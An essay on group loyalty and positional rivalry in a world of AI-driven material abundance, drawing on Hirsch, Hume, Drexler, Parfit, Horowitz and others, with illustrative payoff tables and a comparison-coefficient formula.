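# Group loyalty and group rivalry in a world of material abundance

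## What people can want for their own group, and what abundance can supply

Group loyalty is the habit of wanting good things for one's own family, nation, people or faith ahead of others. Some of these wishes can all be met at once, while others conflict. With enough food, medicine and teaching, two parents who each want their child to thrive can both have what they want. But if their children are in the same class and each parent wants their own child to come first, at least one parent will be disappointed, even if the whole class gets better teachers.

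Wishes of the second sort are common enough to show up in surveys. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 adults in Germany to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds, one where they had more of something than other people and one where they had a larger amount but less than other people. For income, the choice was between €3,000 a month where others get €2,000 and €4,000 where others get €6,000. About a third (32.8 percent) chose the smaller income and higher standing. The share was nearly as high for the IQ of one's own child, the only item on which more people chose the higher standing than the larger amount. Choices between imaginary worlds are weak evidence of how anyone would act. Still, respondents who said they tend to compare themselves with others were also more likely to choose standing over quantity, which suggests that the question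 measured roughly what it was meant to.

Advanced AI makes this a practical question. A value target is what developers build an advanced AI to bring about, or the procedure by which the AI decides what to bring about. A target that includes everyone's wishes for their own groups will include some that cannot all be satisfied. Ideal reflection is the imagined process of working out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had time to think. After such reflection, people might no longer want to see their nation on top, if that wish rests on fear or on false beliefs about foreigners. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would agree in wanting after ideal reflection, depends on how much they would agree.

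### When wishes are compatible

Desires are compatible if a single possible state of affairs would satisfy them all. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Russell (1954) called such desires "compossible", a word he took from Leibniz. Two business partners who want their firm to prosper have compossible desires, but two rivals who each want to be the richer do not. The citizens of a country at war all want victory, so their desires are compossible with each other's but not with the enemy's.

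Whether two groups' wishes are compatible depends on which worlds we count as possible. Suppose two villages depend on one granary, which holds enough food for only one of them. If we count only the worlds that this year's harvest allows, the villagers' wishes to eat are incompatible. If we count every world that nature allows, their wishes are compatible and their only problem is poverty. The wider reading is more useful here, because abundance makes more of those worlds achievable. Even on that reading, the villages' wishes would be incompatible if each wanted to be bigger than the other, because no harvest could satisfy both.

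The test applies to a set of wishes, not to a single wish. If the people of one nation want to be the richest in the world and the people of ten others want only to be comfortable, they can all get what they want. If the people of a second nation also want to be the richest, at least one of the two nations will fall short.

Groups can come into conflict without being selfish. Russell imagined one group that wants the whole world to be communist and another that wants it to be Catholic. Neither wants anything for itself in the ordinary sense, and giving both more money would not settle their conflict. Russell thought they could cooperate only if they also shared some other desire, such as the desire to avoid war.

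### Five kinds of wish

Wishes for one's own group come in five kinds, and they fare very differently under the test.

| Kind | What the person wants | In a family | In a nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | That the group do well, with no condition on how others do | Parents want their daughter to be healthy and to like her work | Citizens want an end to poverty at home |
| Expansive | A partial wish with no upper limit | A grandfather wants as many descendants as possible | Nationalists want as much territory as their country can get |
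| Positional | That the group rank above other groups, or be better off than they are | Parents want their son to be top of the class | Citizens want the largest economy in the world |
| Dominance | That the group have authority over other groups, or that they submit to it | A clan wants the other families in the valley to obey its elders | A people wants its neighbours to take orders from its capital |
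| Spiteful | That another group be harmed, for its own sake | One side of a feud wants the other side's house to burn | A people wants an old enemy to go hungry long after the enemy has ceased to be a threat |

A government may want the strongest army in the region because it fears invasion. Its underlying wish is a partial one, for safety, and it would stop wanting the strongest army if it stopped fearing invasion. Only people who want the lead for itself have a strictly positional wish. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and evolution may have blurred the distinction. Tyssedal (2024), in *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation*, an early draft, suggests that high status gave our ancestors access to mates, food and power often enough to make a taste for status itself an evolutionary advantage.

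Positional and dominance wishes can also be satisfied separately. A country can be the richest on earth without other countries obeying it, and a poor country with a large army can rule richer neighbours.

Expansive wishes lead to competition even without hostility. The grandfather has nothing against other people's grandchildren, but a family of ten that doubles every 25 years has about 11 trillion members after a thousand years. In any finite world, two families that want to keep growing like this will end up competing for the same land and materials, and economic growth only delays this.

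Spite can cause a conflict even if only one side is spiteful, because it clashes with the victim's ordinary wish to do well. Russell held that people who feel malevolence towards each other have incompatible desires. This is true of real feuds because each side also wants to survive. If two clans wanted nothing except each other's ruin, both would get what they wanted if both were ruined.

National songs let people express spite respectably. Russell quoted the lines of the British anthem in which singers ask God to confound the politics of foreigners "and make them fall", and remarked that many people who no longer sang them with gusto still felt the sentiment. Some of that sentiment is surely fear of an enemy rather than spite. Russell also considered a harder case, a man in an asylum consumed by hatred of someone outside. Russell thought it might be better to let the man believe that his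 enemy was suffering than to leave him in a rage, and that the satisfaction, taken by itself, would add a little to the total of good. The man's wish would still be unfulfilled, because he wanted his enemy to be really harmed.

### What abundance leaves scarce

Material abundance means goods and services are so cheap that every group can have all it can use for ordinary purposes. Nobody then needs to take a neighbour's food, housing, medicine or power supply to have enough. Most of what people want for their own group becomes easy to provide for every group at once, but rank, authority and particular places stay scarce.

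In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished the material economy from the positional economy. He never defined a positional good precisely, but he came closest in a passage that Tyssedal quotes in *What is a positional good?* (2025). There, the material economy includes whatever is "amenable to continued increase in productivity per unit of labor input". The positional economy includes goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed way, or that get worse as more people use them.

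Hirsch's examples of the second class are scarce for different reasons. Paintings by the old masters are physically scarce because nobody can make more of them. A status symbol is socially scarce because it stops conferring status once everybody has one. People spoil an undiscovered beach by discovering it, even if the sand and water stay the same, and Hirsch thought that leadership suffers from a similar crowding because people enjoy it less when they share it. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of the same book, he argued that no amount of growth can satiate the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. Hobbes had already described the desire for power as insatiable, and Keynes had said the same of the desire for superiority.

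Growth can even intensify the competition. As Tyssedal reconstructs the argument, people whose basic needs are met turn to goods that were once out of reach, and these tend to be positional. The goods then get crowded, their prices rise as in an auction, or they take longer to reach, as when employers require more and more schooling for the same few leading jobs. Much of the effort is wasted, as in Hirsch's line "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," which Drissen quotes in *A Losing Game*.

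Later writers have changed the definition of a positional good in ways that matter for groups. Economists now usually follow Robert Frank, who calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. Philosophers mostly follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, for whom the good's value depends on the holder's place in the distribution. A degree, for example, is worth less in the job market when everybody has one. Tyssedal argues for returning to Hirsch's definition, which Tyssedal reads as covering scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

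The older version has one large advantage in explaining rivalry between peoples, because it covers quarrels in which nobody cares about rank. Two peoples might regard the same valley as the home of their ancestors, and each want to live there alone. Neither wants to be above the other. Both have plain partial wishes, but the wishes are incompatible because there is only one valley. Partial wishes are therefore peaceful only where people can make more of what they want, or share it without spoiling it.

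### The comparison coefficient

Between indifference to other groups and a pure wish to outdo them there are degrees. The comparison coefficient, r, records how much a group's satisfaction falls when others gain one unit, relative to its rise when the group itself gains one. If x_i is what group i has, its satisfaction is

u_i = x_i − r × (average of the other groups' x)

When r = 0, the group's wish is purely partial. A negative r would describe people who are pleased when others prosper. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) uses a similar formula, in which a person's status is their own consumption minus the average, multiplied by a weight. Economists call this "keeping up with the Joneses".

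The same expression can be written as (1 − r) × x_i plus r × (x_i − the others' average). When r is between 0 and 1, it is the share of the benefit from getting richer that comes from getting ahead of others. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) puts that share at roughly 45 percent for individual income, or an r of 0.45. People may not feel the same way about their nation's wealth as about their own pay.

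If all n groups have the same r and their satisfactions can be put on one scale, their total satisfaction is (1 − r) × total x. Each group's wealth counts once towards its own satisfaction. It is also subtracted from the satisfaction of each of the n − 1 other groups with a weight of r/(n − 1), which adds up to r. Growth in total wealth therefore raises total satisfaction if r is below 1 and lowers it if r is above 1, as when two nations both grow from 10 to 1,000.

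| r | Satisfaction of each nation at 10 | Satisfaction of each nation at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −5 | −500 |

At r = 0.5, growth still does a great deal of good, but half as much as it would if neither nation compared itself with the other. At r = 1, a hundredfold rise in wealth leaves both nations neither better nor worse off. At r = 1.5, the same rise leaves both worse off than if they had stayed poor.

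Only the middle row is strictly zero-sum, meaning that gains and losses cancel exactly. Drissen complains that writers on positional competition use the term far too freely, because gains and losses seldom cancel when one party cares more about the prize than the other. Drissen prefers "win-lose" for contests in which one party can gain only if another loses. At r = 0.5 the two nations are not even in a win-lose contest, because growth raises both.

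But a low r does not make the two nations safe neighbours, because with any r above 0 each still gains by destroying the other's wealth. If both start with 1,000 and r is 0.5, and the first nation destroys half of the second's wealth at no cost to itself, the first nation's satisfaction rises from 500 to 750 and the second's falls from 500 to 0. Retaliation can remove this gain. If each destroys one unit of the other's wealth, each loses 1 and gains r, so both end up worse off when r is below 1. That gives both a reason to keep a truce, which they do not have when r is above 1.

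The same concern gets in the way of cooperation. In the Stag Hunt game, two hunters who work together get 10 each, a hunter who goes after hares alone gets 4, and one who waits for the stag without a partner gets 0. In the 2024 draft, Tyssedal assumes that rank always comes first, so each hunter would rather get 4 while the other gets 0 than have both get 10, and has a motive to desert. That is a strong assumption, but a weaker one is enough, since the formula above gives the same preference at any r greater than 0.6. Tyssedal adds that the problem is less severe when hunters deal with each other repeatedly, because those who keep cooperating will in time outrank those who do not.

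Having more groups also reduces the gain from harming a rival. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that a concern with relative gains does impede cooperation when there are two actors. With n groups, the formula gives a gain of r/(n − 1) from destroying one unit of a single rival's wealth. For eleven nations and r = 0.5, the gain is 0.05, a tenth of the gain for two. This reduction depends on people comparing themselves equally with every other group, which a nation with one traditional enemy may not do.

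The formula makes two other simplifications, which bias it in opposite directions. First, it gives the thousandth unit of wealth the same value as the tenth. If extra wealth matters less and less while a lead over the neighbours matters as much as ever, comparison becomes a larger share of what people care about as they get richer, much as Hirsch expected. Second, the formula gives being ahead the same weight as being behind. Hopkins separates the two and allows for people who mind being behind but get nothing from being ahead. Two equally rich nations of such people would have no motive to damage each other. Where people also dislike being ahead, which Hopkins calls inequity aversion, damaging an equally rich nation would make the attacker feel worse.

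### Rank and authority

Wealth can affect the coefficient because it depends on distances, but rank depends only on order. The ranks of n groups add up to 1 + 2 + … + n, which is n(n+1)/2. For five nations the total is 15, however rich or poor they are. If two of them tie for first and share the top two ranks, each counts as 1.5, and the total is still 15. When one nation climbs from fourth to second, the others fall by a total of two places.

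A tie would not satisfy people who want to be first. Cass (2023) explains why in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, which separates position-sensitive goods from position-defined ones. Education as a means to a job is position-sensitive. Its value depends on relative standing only because of how employers happen to hire, and a society can loosen that link or create more good jobs. First place in a race is position-defined, because it means finishing ahead of the rest. If every runner gets a gold medal, the medal no longer marks what the runners were competing for. Cass cites John Rawls for the general point that high status "assumes other positions beneath it".

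Authority is even more limited, because at most one group can dominate all the others. If two did, each would have authority over the other in the same matters, and neither would be submitting. So if n groups each want to dominate all the rest, at least n − 1 of them must fail. Even if only one group wants to dominate, its wish conflicts with that of any other group that wants to govern itself. But if each group wants only not to be ruled by another, all n can have what they want at once.

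## The view that abundance makes group loyalties compatible

Several writers have argued that people who are devoted to their country but don't want it to rule any other have much less to fight about than they suppose. The modern version of the argument is that a rich enough world could give every family, faith and nation nearly everything it wants for itself, and that the prospect of such wealth makes fighting over shares not worth the risk. An older version concerned trade.

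### Wishing rival nations well

In *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, Hume argued that growth in one nation usually enriches its neighbours. Trading states in the eighteenth century commonly saw a neighbour's commercial success as their own loss, which Hume called a "narrow and malignant opinion". A poor neighbour is a bad customer, because people who make nothing have nothing to give in exchange. Rich neighbours also pass on their skills. By Hume's account, every improvement Britain had made in farming and manufacturing over the previous two centuries came from imitating foreigners. The British first imported foreign goods, complaining that this drained the country of money, and later learned to make the goods themselves.

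Hume argued that England need not fear foreigners learning to make good cloth, even though wool was its main product. He thought a country with natural advantages in wool could lose the trade only through its own idleness or bad government, and that its wool workers could in any case move into linen, silk or iron. The one nation with reason to fear its neighbours' progress was one like the Dutch, who had little land and few products of their own. They lived by carrying and brokering other people's goods, which their neighbours might eventually do for themselves. Hume thought even the Dutch could delay this for generations, and might profit from their neighbours' growth in the meantime.

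Hume's essay ends with a prayer, offered "not only as a man, but as a British subject", for "the flourishing commerce of Germany, Spain, Italy, and even France itself". People could share this wish without loving Britain any less, since anyone who wants Britain to be rich and understands trade should want France to be rich too. This is a good answer to people who favour their own country and misunderstand trade, but it offers nothing to people who want Britain to be richer than France. It also depends on nations needing one another. If advanced machines let each nation make everything at home, no nation would need rich customers or foreign teachers. People would then have less reason to wish neighbouring nations well, but also less reason to covet what those nations own.

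### Why seizing everything becomes a bad bet

A more recent version of the argument does not depend on trade. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk in London, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) considered what would happen to rivalry if AI multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold. Suppose two parties each start with half of the economy. If the economy grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had before. If the economy grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party 200 times richer than it was. Drexler called the range of outcomes in which every party gains enormously "Paretotopia". The name alludes to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists named the Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

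The other half of the argument is that "greed brings risk". A party that tries to take everything provokes an avoidable fight, and it gains little by winning, because a fair share would already have made it extremely rich. Nobody would have to give up their rank in wealth, either. "The billionaires would remain on top, and build starships," Drexler said, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. If people expected such riches, a war over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd.

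A made-up example shows how strong the argument can be. In it, two nations each own half of today's world economy, and each nation's satisfaction equals the natural logarithm of its wealth, so doubling a nation's wealth adds about 0.7 to its satisfaction, however rich it already is. The economy is about to grow. If the nations share, each keeps half of the larger economy. If one tries to seize everything and fails, it keeps its current wealth but gets none of the growth.

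| Size of the new economy | Satisfaction added by taking half | Satisfaction added by taking everything | Seizure pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 0.4 | 1.1 | 63% |
| 1,000 times today's | 6.9 | 7.6 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 times today's | 13.8 | 14.5 | 5% |

If the economy grows a thousandfold, a group that keeps its half becomes a thousand times richer, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. Seizing the other half would add only 0.7. If an attempt to seize everything fails with probability p, and failure leaves the group with its present wealth, the attempt is worth 7.6 × (1 − p) on average. This beats a certain 6.9 only if p is below about 9 percent. If a failed attempt led to a war that left the group with a thousandth of its present wealth, the limit would fall to just under 5 percent.

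But this deters only nations that think they might well lose. A nation with a long lead in military AI could estimate its chance of failure at less than 9 percent, and that estimate might be correct.

The argument has its full force only if leaders choose while the enormous gain is still ahead of them and still at risk. Once both nations have their share of the thousandfold economy, conquering the other still adds 0.7, as it would today. If a failed attack then cost the attacker half its wealth, attacking would pay whenever success was more likely than failure, whether the world was rich or poor. In his written version of the argument, published in 2024 and also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler accepts that leaders must face what is in effect a single decision, viewed from their present position. A person on $100,000 a year would be far keener to double that income than to get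 $200 million instead of $100 million.

The written version also makes two concessions about wishes that are not partial. Vast growth eases rivalry over status only "to some degree", and the value people put on power over others "remains problematic".

### Groups that want different things

The logarithm example treats wealth as a single quantity, but groups often care about different parts of it and can then do better than an even split. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik imagined two movements racing to build the first AI able to impose its makers' values on the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an equal chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each on average.

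A compromise would be better for both sides, because the ecologists care more about variety and large, majestic animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposed that this deal would be worth about 60 to each side, with no gamble. The 60 is invented, but such deals can generally be expected to produce a gain because each side gives up what it values least. Two peoples who claim the same region could strike a similar deal if one cared most about its shrines and the other about its harbours.

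Such a deal need not be equal. Tomasik expected each side's share to match its chance of winning a fight, so that stronger sides get more, and he saw no way to avoid this. People who dislike risk find a deal more attractive. Someone who only wants to live forever needs just a tiny share of the universe, and would much rather have that share for certain than gamble for the whole. Holy places are harder to bargain over. Offering people money for something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to give it up, although they may exchange it for something else they hold sacred.

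Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply the same idea to whole galaxies in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about how good the future could be after the arrival of advanced AI. In their example, most people have common-sense ideas about what a good society is like, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into its own utopia, and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future that is very nearly as good as possible by its own standards, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and the utilitarians lose very little by giving up one.

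Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if one group cared only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could agree to build a single society of people who are both blissful and wise. Each group would get far more of what it values than if they divided the resources and built separate societies.

A very lopsided split of resources can satisfy two groups. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a future in which people could create digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. For a total utilitarian, the last option is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital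 minds everything. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because 0.01 percent of such an economy would still be an astronomical fortune. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder task is keeping the arrangement stable, so that neither group later tramples on the other.

Each of these examples pairs a group that is easy to satisfy with one that is not, or two groups that care about different things. Two peoples can fit this pattern, for instance when one is attached to its homeland and the other only wants room, but spare galaxies don't help if both want the same homeland.

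### Wishes with no upper limit

The case for sharing also depends on extra wealth mattering less and less, which may not hold for expansive wishes. A nation that wants as much territory as it can get may value the thousandth province as much as the first. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to its wealth, half of a thousandfold economy is worth only half as much to it as the whole, and trying to seize everything is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is below about 50 percent, rather than 9 percent.

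Some wishes even have increasing returns. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half the matter in the universe would be worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it, so this agent would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter to a guarantee of getting half. Tomasik thought such agents are rare. An empire would be similar if its citizens wanted every inhabited world and would find little satisfaction in half of them.

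Growth does not satisfy expansive wishes for long. The grandfather's family from the earlier example, doubling every 25 years, would use up a thousandfold increase in resources in 250 years. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict the number of children, perhaps by quota or by requiring parents to set aside money for each child's needs in advance. Such rules can keep the peace between growing groups, but they do it by leaving the wish for unlimited descendants unfulfilled.

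Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect expansive wishes to have more influence on spending as people grow richer. People spend first on whatever matters most to them at the time. Once they have enough food, comfort and safety, more of these adds little, and they turn to wishes that take more to satisfy. In an extremely rich society, those wishes could absorb nearly all of the resources even if they were weak to begin with. For example, a very rich country could spend almost everything it has on a mild wish for more territory that a poor country would never act on.

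Some of the slow wishes will be generous, such as the wish to help strangers, but others will not. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want more and more shrines to themselves, or more galaxies as collector's items. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay, MacAskill compares collecting galaxies to collecting stamps. They also doubt that wealth by itself makes people generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 percent return would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this is weak evidence about a world a thousand times richer, but it gives little support to the hope that the rich run out of things to want for themselves.

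Groups with wishes of this kind have less to offer each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob seem more alike, but each would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, because no temple can serve both gods as each requires. Neighbouring nations may be in Annie and Bob's position, since they tend to want the same sorts of land, monuments and descendants, each for its own people.

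Even so, two expansive groups need not fight. If each has an even chance of winning everything and its satisfaction is proportional to its wealth, a guaranteed half is worth as much as the gamble, and any damage from fighting makes the split the better choice. The groups may also value different materials. In another of Tomasik's examples, one side needs planets with iron and carbon, the other needs stars for energy, and both gain by swapping. But neither will ever have enough, and each would take the other's share if it could do so safely.

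This is a reason to settle the terms early. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a bargain struck today might give many people most of what they want, because they still have wishes that take few resources to satisfy. Once they become very rich, only the wishes that take a lot of resources would be left. Tomasik favoured dividing the universe before the first self-copying spacecraft leave, partly because later bargaining would be so slow. A message from the edge of our supercluster to its centre would take 55 million years, and the reply would take just as long. Nobody at the centre could easily check whether a distant colony was keeping its promises.

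### When favouring one's own leaves everyone worse off

Wishes that favor one's own can cause trouble even when they have a limit and nobody wants to come first. Parfit (1984) described "Parent's Dilemmas" in *Reasons and Persons*. In one of them, two parents cannot communicate, and each can either benefit their own child or give the other's child a somewhat larger benefit. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each give 2 units to their own child or 3 units to the other's. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the order of outcomes in Parfit's case.

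| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ana's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana helps her own child** | Ana's child 2, Ben's child 2 | Ana's child 5, Ben's child 0 |
| **Ana helps Ben's child** | Ana's child 0, Ben's child 5 | Ana's child 3, Ben's child 3 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana's child gets 2 more units if Ana helps her own child. The same is true for Ben and his child. So if each parent does what is best for their own child, both children get 2 units when they could have had 3. Abundance does not change this. If every number in the table were a thousand times larger, the children would get 2,000 each instead of 3,000. They would be very well off, but they would still have a third less than they could have had because of their parents' loyalty.

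Parfit thought that dilemmas between two parents are unlikely, but that versions with many people are very common. In one, poor fishermen feed their families from a shrinking stock of fish. Each man's children eat slightly better if he takes a larger catch, whatever the others do, but if nobody limits his catch, all the children eat much worse than if everyone did. Governments that put their own citizens first can face the same dilemma. In an arms race, for example, each country's new weapons may make its own people safer and its neighbours less safe, until they are all in more danger than when they started. Drexler hoped that purely defensive systems could end such races, because a country could then protect itself without alarming others.

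The usual reply is that people can make binding agreements. Parfit showed that a loyal parent has reason to want one. If the parents could talk, each could promise to stop putting their own child first on condition that all the others promise the same. Joining is the best thing each can do for their own child, because the others will keep the promise only if everyone joins. Ana has reason to make a deal with Ben even if she doesn't care about his child at all, because the deal gives her own child 3 instead of 2.

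The agreement need not include everybody. Suppose ten nations can each pay 1 unit towards a common project, such as protecting a shared sea, and every unit paid brings each of the ten 0.3. If only three pay, each payer gets back 0.9 and loses 0.1. If four pay, each gets back 1.2 and is 0.2 better off than if nobody had paid. Four is the smallest number of nations that could gain by acting together, and Parfit proposed that each ought to contribute if it believes that enough others will for the group to reach a threshold of this kind. But a promise to contribute is not enough if nations can break it without consequence, because each of the four would do better by dropping out while the other three pay. It would then get 0.9 for nothing instead of a net 0.2.

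Love can also prevent cooperation that would benefit both sides. In Parfit's most extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Two children live if both strangers save one of their own, and six live if both save three of the other's. Parfit accepted that loving parents might find it impossible to let their own child die for this, but still thought it better on the whole for parents to love their children. He thought governments, however, ought to be able to stop favouring their own citizens when that would be better for the citizens of every country.

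How well agreements can solve the problem depends on who enforces them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad" contracts possible and bargaining very easy, but they warn that some groups could use threats to get a better deal. Tomasik was less sure about the period before superintelligence, and compared the development of AI to the "wild west", where courts and contracts are weak.

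Not every group stands to gain from an agreement, however. Parfit's argument covers only cases in which every party is worse off when each favours its own. He noted that the rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and personal attendants, could happily accept a world in which nobody helps strangers in distress. Similarly, a nation strong enough to do well when every government looks after its own would have no self-interested reason to sign unless the others offered it something more or, like the would-be conqueror of the thousandfold economy, it had too much to lose from a fight.

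## The view that rank and dominance stay scarce in any world

The deals described so far give each side resources or safety, which growth makes easier to provide. Neither satisfies a wish to rank above others, because that wish requires someone else to rank lower. Defenders of this view therefore expect conflicts over rank and dominance to last however rich the world becomes.

### Wishes that need a loser

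Hobbes made this argument in *De Cive*, a treatise on government that appeared in English in 1651. He held that people seek each other's company either for gain or for glory, meaning a high opinion of oneself. He thought gain could hold a society together because people who help each other get more of it, but glory could not because it depends on comparison, and if everyone has it then "no man hath it". He thought violence arose less often from glory than from several people wanting the same thing when they could neither share nor divide it. Abundance would end many quarrels of the second kind, but it would not reduce quarrels over glory.

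Keynes made a similar distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, but thought relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. The essay then largely drops relative needs and concludes that humanity may solve its economic problem within a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important growth in population. The assumption about war is a large one if nations fight partly over relative needs.

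The economist Ugo Pagano made this idea more exact. His early draft, *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, classifies goods by t, the fraction of one person's unit that reaches somebody else.

| What Robinson gets | What Friday gets from it | t | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish to eat | Nothing | 0 | Private |
| A beacon to see by | The same light | 1 | Pure public |
| Authority over Friday | The same amount of authority, but as the one who must obey | −1 | Pure positional |

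When one person has a positive amount of a pure positional good, someone else must have an equal negative amount. Robinson Crusoe could not have any authority before Friday arrived, because there was nobody to obey him. Pagano therefore does not count unspoilt beaches and other naturally scarce things as positional goods, though Hirsch did. People of similar means could share a beach equally, but they could not all have authority over one another.

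The same good can have different values of t for different people. National security is a textbook public good inside a country, because an army that protects one citizen protects the rest. But it can be positional between rival countries, because people in one country feel threatened by the army that makes people in the other feel safe.

Pagano's scheme also explains why people put too much effort into positional goods. Suppose a nation would gain 10 from ruling a neighbour but lose 3 in conquering it, and the neighbour would lose 8. The losses total 11, so the conquest does more harm than good. But the conqueror counts only its own gain and loss, and goes ahead. With public goods, people make the opposite error. Those who pay for beacons ignore the benefit to everyone else, so they build too few.

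Alberti objected, much as Drissen did, that the loser may not feel the loss as strongly as the winner feels the gain. In the conquest example, the neighbour's loss could be 2 or 20. The conflict remains either way, because one side gets what it wants only if the other has less of it.

### Why neither growth nor reform removes the conflict

Governments can make it less important to have more schooling than others, for example by requiring employers to ignore qualifications that a job does not need. Cass argues that no such reform, and no amount of economic growth, can make relative position matter less for goods defined by rank, such as first place in a race.

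Cass's main example, however, is equal citizenship, a position-defined good that everybody can have. It consists in ranking neither above nor below one's fellow citizens. Equal shares of rights and resources are not enough, because a group might receive its share out of pity. People must receive these things because they are equals, and everyone must know that everyone else has them. Allowing some inequality might raise the incomes of the people at the bottom, but it cannot improve their rank, because any rise in one citizen's rank lowers somebody else's.

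Nations could stand in a similar relation if each governed itself and recognized the others as equals. All nations could therefore want equal standing without conflict, even though that wish is entirely about relative position. The conflict comes from wanting to rank above others.

### Peoples that compare themselves

People might want to outdo their colleagues without caring how their nation ranks. The case for lasting group conflict therefore needs evidence that people want their group to be superior to others.

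In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), the political scientist Donald Horowitz drew on dozens of divided societies. Wikisum's *Horowitz*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, outlines his theory. People whose identity is closely tied to their ethnic group judge their own worth partly by comparing that group with others. The relative welfare of the groups can then matter more to them than the welfare of the whole society. Control of the government becomes an end in itself because it confirms the group's worth and protects its survival. This helps explain bitter disputes over official languages, since people read the status of a language as the status of its speakers.

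Horowitz thought that economic competition explained less than many scholars supposed. In many divided societies the groups do different kinds of work, so they seldom compete for the same jobs or customers. But Horowitz also described leaders who urged their group to catch up with a more successful one. If people follow that advice, the groups start to compete for the same positions, which makes comparison and material interest harder to separate than his theory implies.

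Horowitz (1998), in *Structure and Strategy in Ethnic Conflict*, suggested that a majority may not want to promise a minority fair treatment. It may prefer a country in which it dominates the minority, and expect to defeat any resistance. This challenges a popular explanation of civil war, in which a minority breaks away because the majority cannot make a believable promise of fair treatment, even though both would prefer to live together on fair terms. In a talk, *Group Loyalty and Ethnic Violence*, Horowitz described such an attitude in Sudan, that outsiders who do not belong somewhere else "at least belong under our thumbs". These remarks show that a wish to dominate is a serious possibility, but they don't show how many members of a typical majority have it.

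Statistical evidence on civil war fits a concern with relative position, but it also fits other motives. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (2011) compared the wealth of ethnic groups around the world, taking account of their access to political power. Both richer and poorer groups were more likely to be involved in civil war than groups close to the national average. Poverty alone cannot explain why this was true of the richer groups. But a rich group might fight to keep its taxes at home, and a poor one for a fair share of the budget, without either caring about rank.

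The political theorist Francis Fukuyama (1992), in *The End of History and the Last Man*, called the desire for superiority "megalothymia". A tyrant who invades and enslaves a neighbouring people has it. Fukuyama gave two reasons for expecting most of humanity to arrive at liberal democracy, one economic and the other a "struggle for recognition". On this view, prosperity satisfies people's desire for things but does not by itself give them the recognition they want. Fukuyama did not hope for megalothymia to disappear, since without some wish to be better than others there would be little art, music or intellectual life. A painter's ambition is positional, as a tyrant's is, but it does not require other people to submit.

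Great powers may compete for standing too. The game theorist John Harsanyi wrote in 1976 that social status seemed to be the most important incentive apart from economic payoffs. NSI (2019) quotes him in a discussion of what makes a state a great power. In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), Wohlforth argued that when one state is far stronger than the rest, the ranking is clear and few states dispute it. When several are about equally strong, the ranking is unclear, and more of them feel that they deserve a higher place. He therefore expected a return to several evenly matched powers to make war more likely, even if they had little material reason to fight.

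If Wohlforth is right, a technology that made the leading nations equally rich could increase their rivalry over status. But the recent record supports his view only weakly. His main case for peace under a single leading power was the period after the Cold War, and the 2012 book version of the article concedes that many scholars doubt whether one power's dominance caused that peace.

### Whether satisfied people become keener rivals

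Some writers, including Hirsch, go further and argue that growth makes rivalry matter more, because people turn to rank once their other wants are met. Pagano adds that a person can enjoy only so many goods, but that competition for rank can drive people to accumulate wealth without limit, because any lead lasts only until a rival gets richer too.

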